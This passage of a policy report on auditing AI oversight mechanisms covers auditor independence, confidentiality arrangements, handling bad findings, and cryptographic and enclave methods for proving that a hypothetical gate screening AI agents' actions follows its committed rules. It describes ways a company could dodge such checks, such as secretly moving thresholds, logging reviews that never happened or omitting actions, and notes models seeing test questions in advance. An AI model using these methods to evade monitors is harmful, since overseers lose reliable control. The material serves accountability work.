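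### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits. Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped design, and warns that customers may mistake a favourable report of narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

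Desai's company already sells accredited services, so it would benefit from some of the remedies, such as accreditation and minimum qualifications. Strict qualifications could also exclude small research groups that understand AI models better than established audit firms do. These are reasons to be careful about the remedies, but the accord still has the gap that Desai points out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar case, and some of its contributors also have an interest. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which evaluate or certify products, including AI systems. The paper argues that a company should not make an auditor's payment depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor that wants to be hired again or keep its access still has a reason to be lenient.

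Such an auditor may also depend heavily on one client. A firm with annual revenue of $4 million that does one AAL-2 audit for $1 million gets a quarter of its revenue from that client. Frontier developers are few, so the firm can't easily replace the client. A ban on working at two AI companies at once would increase this dependence if it applied to the whole firm, because the firm could have only one such client at a time. If the ban applied only to individuals, the firm could assign separate teams to separate companies.

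The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even though the true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested another system on a randomly selected group of plants. A central fund paid randomly assigned auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

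The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from payment alone. It also concerned measurements that a second technician could repeat within days. A second auditor of the invented gate could similarly relabel a sample of the same actions if the company kept the original records.

A regulator could use the Gujarat system for AI audits by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditor itself. But it would need a list of competent auditors, and few firms have the necessary skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. The paper also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Under the accord, companies still do the hiring. Anthropic's first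 embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying Faculty, although it has said that such evaluation should not work this way.

### State audit mandates

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report and let the state's attorney general see the full version on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

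A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Large developers therefore have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use them. New York's RAISE Act also lets developers choose whether to use outside evaluators.

SB 1047 would have specified what the auditor could see, who could read the full report and who would publish the rest. But the developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor. The audit would have checked compliance with the bill's rules on catastrophic harm, so it might not have covered a gate that let agents delete users' files.

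### Audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even when their algorithms are secret. It would not normally cover a coding agent, but it deals with each of the terms that the White House accord leaves open.

A platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must keep confidential information secret, but by law this duty must not get in the way of the audit. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't sell the platform other services connected with the audit in the 12 months before or after it, and can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

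The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor also recommends changes. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe what it will do instead.

The platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential information, but it must then send the complete version to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. The Commission can therefore compare the two versions.

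The DSA still lets the platform choose its auditor, so the problem seen in Gujarat remains. The waiting periods prevent an auditor from also advising the platform on the audited matters, but the auditor may still hope to win another nine annual contracts.

Since October 2025, the DSA has also let researchers apply to a national regulator for data that platforms don't publish, if they need it to study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results for free. If the regulator accepts the application, the platform has 15 days to object that access would endanger its security or its trade secrets. A platform that objects must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator decides.

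Under this procedure, the company doesn't choose the researcher or make the final decision about what is secret. The regulator's role resembles in camera review, except that the researcher also sees the data. If a law extended the procedure to AI gates, a researcher could use it to obtain a random sample of low-scoring actions. The company could propose removing file names or having the researcher work on its premises, but it couldn't simply refuse.

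Access rights need enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Protecting secrets without controlling the findings

Companies have reason to worry about leaks, because an auditor who has read a simple risk formula can't be made to forget it and may later work for a rival. The arrangements below reduce that danger, but each can weaken the audit if the company drafts it too broadly.

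| Arrangement | Protection for the company | Danger to the audit | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order or confidentiality agreement | The auditor is liable for leaks | The auditor stays silent about anything the company calls secret | A list of what is secret, which excludes error rates |
| Secure reading room | Nobody takes a copy away | The auditor can't run its own tests | Enough computing power and the auditor's own tools |
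| Company observer | Someone notices copying | The company learns which cases the auditor will test | The observer may watch only for copying |
| Ban on working for rivals | Secrets don't move with people | Few experts can accept the job | The ban applies to individuals, for a fixed time |
| Confidential annex | The public report contains no secrets | Bad findings end up in the annex | The auditor decides where a finding goes |

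US courts have used several of these terms in patent cases for years, because competitors often have to examine each other's software. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order. Under it, the other side's lawyers and approved experts read source code on a secured computer with no network connection. They can't copy the code, but they can ask for printouts of limited portions for their reports and court filings. The code's owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record or copy anything. People who have seen the other side's most sensitive technical material also can't help draft or amend patent claims in the same field for two years after the case ends.

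The limit on the observer would address a problem with one of the ideas that Reuters reported. An employee who watches for copying protects the formula, but if that employee also reads the auditor's test cases, they could warn colleagues, who might have the gate ready for those cases the next day. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments in which the auditor can't leak the company's secrets and the company can't observe or influence the tests. It also describes clean teams, a practice from company mergers in which team members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

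A reading room suits a short formula better than a large model. An auditor could check the formula's few pages in an afternoon, and might reasonably be required to leave all notes in the room. Auditing a gate built on a language model requires running thousands of searches, so a single laptop in a locked room would not be adequate.

An auditor can publish a report and give a confidential annex only to selected readers. For the invented gate, the public report could include the error rates, the auditor's conclusion and the fact that a threshold had moved. The annex could contain the formula, the thresholds and examples of dangerous actions that the gate missed. The company's board and a regulator would receive both parts.

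A count of redactions would then show the public how much was missing. The auditor might report that the company had made 12 redactions, of which nine concerned the formula, two the thresholds and one a customer's name. The auditor should also say whether any redaction affected the conclusion, as METR did in 2025, because the count alone can mislead. For example, 40 redacted input names may matter less than one redacted false-negative rate. The contract should let the auditor publish any disagreement with a redaction.

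### What happens after a bad finding?

A company that hears about a problem before publication can fix it. An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic dealt with many of the earlier issues during the review. This is good for safety, and readers know about it because METR published both sets of numbers.

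If an audit report left out the figures from before a repair, a company could look as if it had never had a problem. Suppose the auditor of the invented gate finds 285 unchecked unauthorised actions in October, and the company lowers its threshold so that only 90 run unchecked in November. The report should contain both figures, because a customer who used the gate in October needs to know that its files may be affected, and because the company's predictions deserve less trust even after the repair.

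A finding can also become outdated when the company changes the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded until the auditor had checked the change. This would prevent a company from advertising an audit of version 3.1 of its gate while running version 3.2 with different thresholds.

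The company may also refuse auditors access after a bad finding, or when it expects one. If a company withholds evidence that could be important, financial auditors must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and say why. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors similarly draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that someone independent settle disputes about whether the reason was good.

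The contract has to allow the auditor to announce that it has stopped the audit. The auditor could say only "we did not complete the audit because the company withheld its November logs", which would reveal no trade secret but would give customers a reason to ask for the logs. If the contract lets the company keep the auditor's exit secret, customers may never learn that the logs were withheld.

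## Can cryptography prove that the stated score was used?

An auditor who has read a company's scoring formula still may not know whether the company used it. Cryptography can let the company commit to a formula in advance and later prove that it produced a particular score, without revealing the formula. But the proof covers only the calculation, so the score may still be a poor guide to risk.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed this approach in *Accountable Algorithms* for automated decisions such as granting visas and choosing tax returns to audit. They aim for procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixes its rules before it sees the cases and applies them consistently. They argue that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A taxpayer could read the published rule for selecting returns and still wonder whether an official had singled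 them out.

### Sealing the rule in advance

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Once the company publishes it, they can't change the contents, and nobody else can read them until the company opens it. One common method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

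commitment = Hash(rule + random number)

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule. If the company published the hash of its upper threshold alone, and the threshold was a whole percentage, an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long random number before hashing creates far too many combinations to try. The company keeps that number secret and reveals it with the rule if a court orders it to open the commitment.

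Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. They acknowledge that a company could publish a commitment it can't open, or refuse to open a real one. An outsider would then know that the company had misbehaved, but not how. An authority could respond by assuming the worst about the missing contents, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

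### A log that reveals changes

The company also has to fix its audit records, so that it can't rewrite them once it knows the outcomes. It can do this with a hash chain, in which each record's hash depends on the one before:

hash of record k = Hash(record k + hash of record k − 1)

If the company later edits record 48,213 of 100,000, that record's hash changes, and so do the 51,787 hashes after it. A computer can recalculate them all quickly, so the chain doesn't prevent undetected edits if only the company has a copy. But if the company sends the latest hash to an auditor every hour, it can't rewrite anything older than an hour without contradicting a hash the auditor already has.

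Such a log is tamper-evident, which means the company can still change its files but can't hide the change. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for governments that access encrypted data under secret rules. Officials could not back-date entries, and the public could check that the records followed the rules without seeing either.

### Proving a score without revealing the formula

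A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the company makes separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, the inputs in a particular case, and the result. It then proves that applying the rule to the inputs gives the result. The auditor learns that the three match, but not what the rule is.

To make such a proof, software breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications and encodes the steps as a mathematical curve. The auditor's software then checks the curve at random points. This works because different curves rarely meet. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once, so if a false calculation produces the wrong line, checking one random point out of a million will miss the error at most one time in a million. Real proofs use more complicated curves and far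 more points, and they mix in random numbers so that the auditor can't work out the formula from the answers.

The same method can prove facts about the rule itself. Kroll and colleagues describe proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A company with a gate for AI agents could similarly prove that a score did not depend on which account submitted the action, which would address the worry that the gate is stricter for an auditor's test accounts.

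### A month at the invented gate

On November 1, the hypothetical company publishes a commitment to its scoring model and its two thresholds, 1% and 20%. During the month it logs 100,000 actions, each with a commitment to the inputs, and sends the latest hash to the auditor every hour. At the end of the month, the auditor draws 300 records at random. The company commits to a secret number, the auditor announces another, and the two numbers together determine which records to check, so that neither side controls the draw.

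For each of the 300 sampled decisions, the company proves that the committed model produces the logged score and that the committed thresholds produce the logged treatment. If every proof passes, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least about 99% of the logged scores and treatments match what a rule fixed on November 1 produces from the logged inputs.

The remaining 1% could be 1,000 actions, enough to hide an important change. Suppose the company secretly raises its upper threshold, so that 250 of the 500 high-scoring actions get a second automated check instead of human review. A random sample of 300 from the whole log has only a 53% chance of including any of those 250. The auditor should therefore also sample separately from the actions that received each treatment. The second check now handles 4,750 actions, and a sample of 60 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one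 that should have gone to a person.

The table shows what the company could do with one of the 250, an action that scored 35%, and what the auditor would find when checking it.

| Company's choice | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|
| Log the score and the second check truthfully | The company can't prove that the committed thresholds give this treatment |
| Log a score of 15% instead | The company can't prove that the committed model gives this score |
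| Edit the record at the end of the month | The hashes no longer match |
| Publish a new commitment with the higher threshold | The date of the new commitment, but not the new threshold |
| Log a human review that never happened | Nothing wrong, because the record follows the rule |
| Leave the action out of the log | Nothing, unless someone else has a record of it |

If the company shows the auditor its thresholds in confidence, the auditor can use a spreadsheet to check all 100,000 treatments against their scores. The company then needs proofs only for the scores. To catch invented reviews, the auditor has to look outside the log, for example at whether the company employed enough reviewers to read 500 actions.

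### What do the proofs cost?

In 2024, proving facts about a neural network was practical only if the network was fairly small. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit. A developer using ZKAudit makes a cryptographic commitment to its training data and model, proves that training on the data produced the model, and then proves that its answers to an auditor's questions are correct. The researchers tested it on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image network, with up to about 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds.

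Some of the audits were cheap. Checking whether the recommender was hiding a film cost $0.42 when the auditor measured the film's rank to within five percentage points and $10.59 when the margin was one point. A copyright check on a set of flower photographs cost $108. Testing how the recommendations would change under different training cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove the training twice.

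ZKAudit hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. For a short risk formula, the architecture could be much of the secret. ZKAudit also doesn't protect against manipulated training data. A company could prove that it trained its gate on a given set of labelled actions even if many of the labels were wrong.

Later systems handle much larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, with a proving time of 130.6 seconds per 512-token challenge for the largest. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

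*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to the invented audit. In its example, a lender proves that its approved but secret model produced its credit scores. For a model with 7,800 parameters, each proof took 0.74 seconds to make on a workstation and 0.15 seconds to check. Making the proof takes about 100,000 times as long as calculating the score, but only because the score takes a few millionths of a second to calculate.

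If the gate is a large language model, the company needs a different kind of system. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), for 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. By Solberg's account, it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token, and proves about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens, which would be enough for a gate that answers yes or no.

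The table applies these speeds to the invented gate, assuming that each decision needs one proof and the company uses one machine.

| Model | Time per proof | 300 sampled decisions | All 100,000 decisions | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, 7,800 parameters | 0.74 seconds | 4 minutes | 21 hours | Yes |
| MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | 39 minutes | 9 days | Yes |
| FlashProve, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds | 46 minutes | 11 days | Yes |
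| Sable, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 8 hours | 107 days | No |

The machines and input lengths differ, so the table doesn't show which system is best. But a company with a small scoring model could prove every decision, and one with a large language model could at least prove a sample.

### Proving the model that customers use

Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. One converted 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The company would therefore have to use the converted model in its live gate for its proofs to apply to the gate that customers use.

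In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to leave the live model unchanged by proving that each step stayed within a permitted rounding error. This still takes a lot of computation. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song also has not finished showing that this version is zero-knowledge.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, accept small numerical differences and look for suspicious patterns across a random sample of requests. Their system slows the service by only about 1%. The number of requests to check is:

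N = ln η / ln(1 − α × d)

Here η is the chance of missing a dishonest company, α is the share of requests on which it cheats, and d is the chance that checking one of those requests detects the cheating. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and d is 1%, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. This suits the cheating that Guo and colleagues consider, such as replacing the advertised model with a cheaper one. It would work badly for the gate's secret threshold, which affects only 0.25% of actions. With the same d, the auditor would need about 120,000 checks, more than the number of actions in the log.

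### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that hides code and data even from the computer's operator. It can require much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because it runs the ordinary calculation. The auditor learns which code is inside from a signed report called an attestation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how the processor and GPU prove that they are genuine with keys that their manufacturers burned into them. If the attestation includes a hash of the scoring model, the auditor can compare it with the hash the company committed to on November 1.

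Tinfoil (2026), an enclave provider, describes how an audit could work inside an enclave. The auditor brings the test data and the code to run it, the developer brings the model, and the auditor leaves with only the results. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown from using an enclave at about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

Enclaves can also hide the auditor's tests from the company. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running safety tests in enclaves when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. Users could then verify that the model they are using is the one that passed.

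### Double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, Google announced tests of this kind on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, the institute behind the four assurance levels, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The aim, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, was to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. Both tests used software from the non-profit OpenMined, whose *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

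Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*), but only on public material, including the old model GPT-2. Using real secrets added a problem. Google wanted to hide the code that runs its model, and the evaluators wanted to hide the code that grades the answers, but either side's hidden code could copy the other's secrets and send them out.

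According to MINT Research, *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report on the tests, describes a solution in which each side may black out parts of its code. Those parts can use only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. Software checks this, and the enclave runs only after both sides approve. An evaluator can accept code it can't read because that code has no way to send the prompts to Google.

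The tests did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using approved functions, so AVERI agreed to run it without fully inspecting it. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation, and outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. The report puts the slowdown below 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements, and says the main expense was legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, so the public learned how the method works but not how safe the model is.

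An auditor of the invented gate could use the same method for planted actions. The company could not prepare for the test cases, and the auditor would not see the formula.

Enclaves require trust in the hardware makers, because a flaw in the chip could expose the secrets or let someone falsify the results. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect its H100 GPU against "sophisticated physical attacks". Such attacks are a greater concern in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company under audit may own the machine. Running the enclave in a data centre that neither side controls would reduce the danger. A zero-knowledge proof avoids it, because the auditor doesn't need to trust the machine that made the proof.

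### What the auditor still has to check

The invented gate would pass every proof described here, even though its low tier contains three times as many unauthorised actions as predicted. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy.

A company could also use a system like ZKAudit to prove that it calculated its reliability table correctly from a committed set of labels, but not that its reviewers labelled the actions correctly.

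Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a company could keep proving facts about an approved model while running a different one. This would be harder if the gate gave the customer a signed receipt for every action, with a commitment to the score and treatment and the action's position in the log. A customer whose receipt doesn't match the log has evidence that the company changed or omitted a record. If the company arranges its hashes as a tree instead of a chain, the customer can check one receipt against a log of 100,000 actions with about 17 hashes, without seeing anyone else's records. An action that never went through the gate would have no receipt, but the customer might notice the action in its own logs.

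A dishonest company can still lie about whatever the proofs don't cover. Scaramuzza and colleagues argue that the proofs are still useful because they shift the need for trust, though they don't eliminate it. The auditor no longer has to trust the company's claim that it used a secret formula consistently, which is very hard to check from outside. The auditor still has to check whether the labels are right, the log is complete and people really reviewed the actions, but can do so without the formula.
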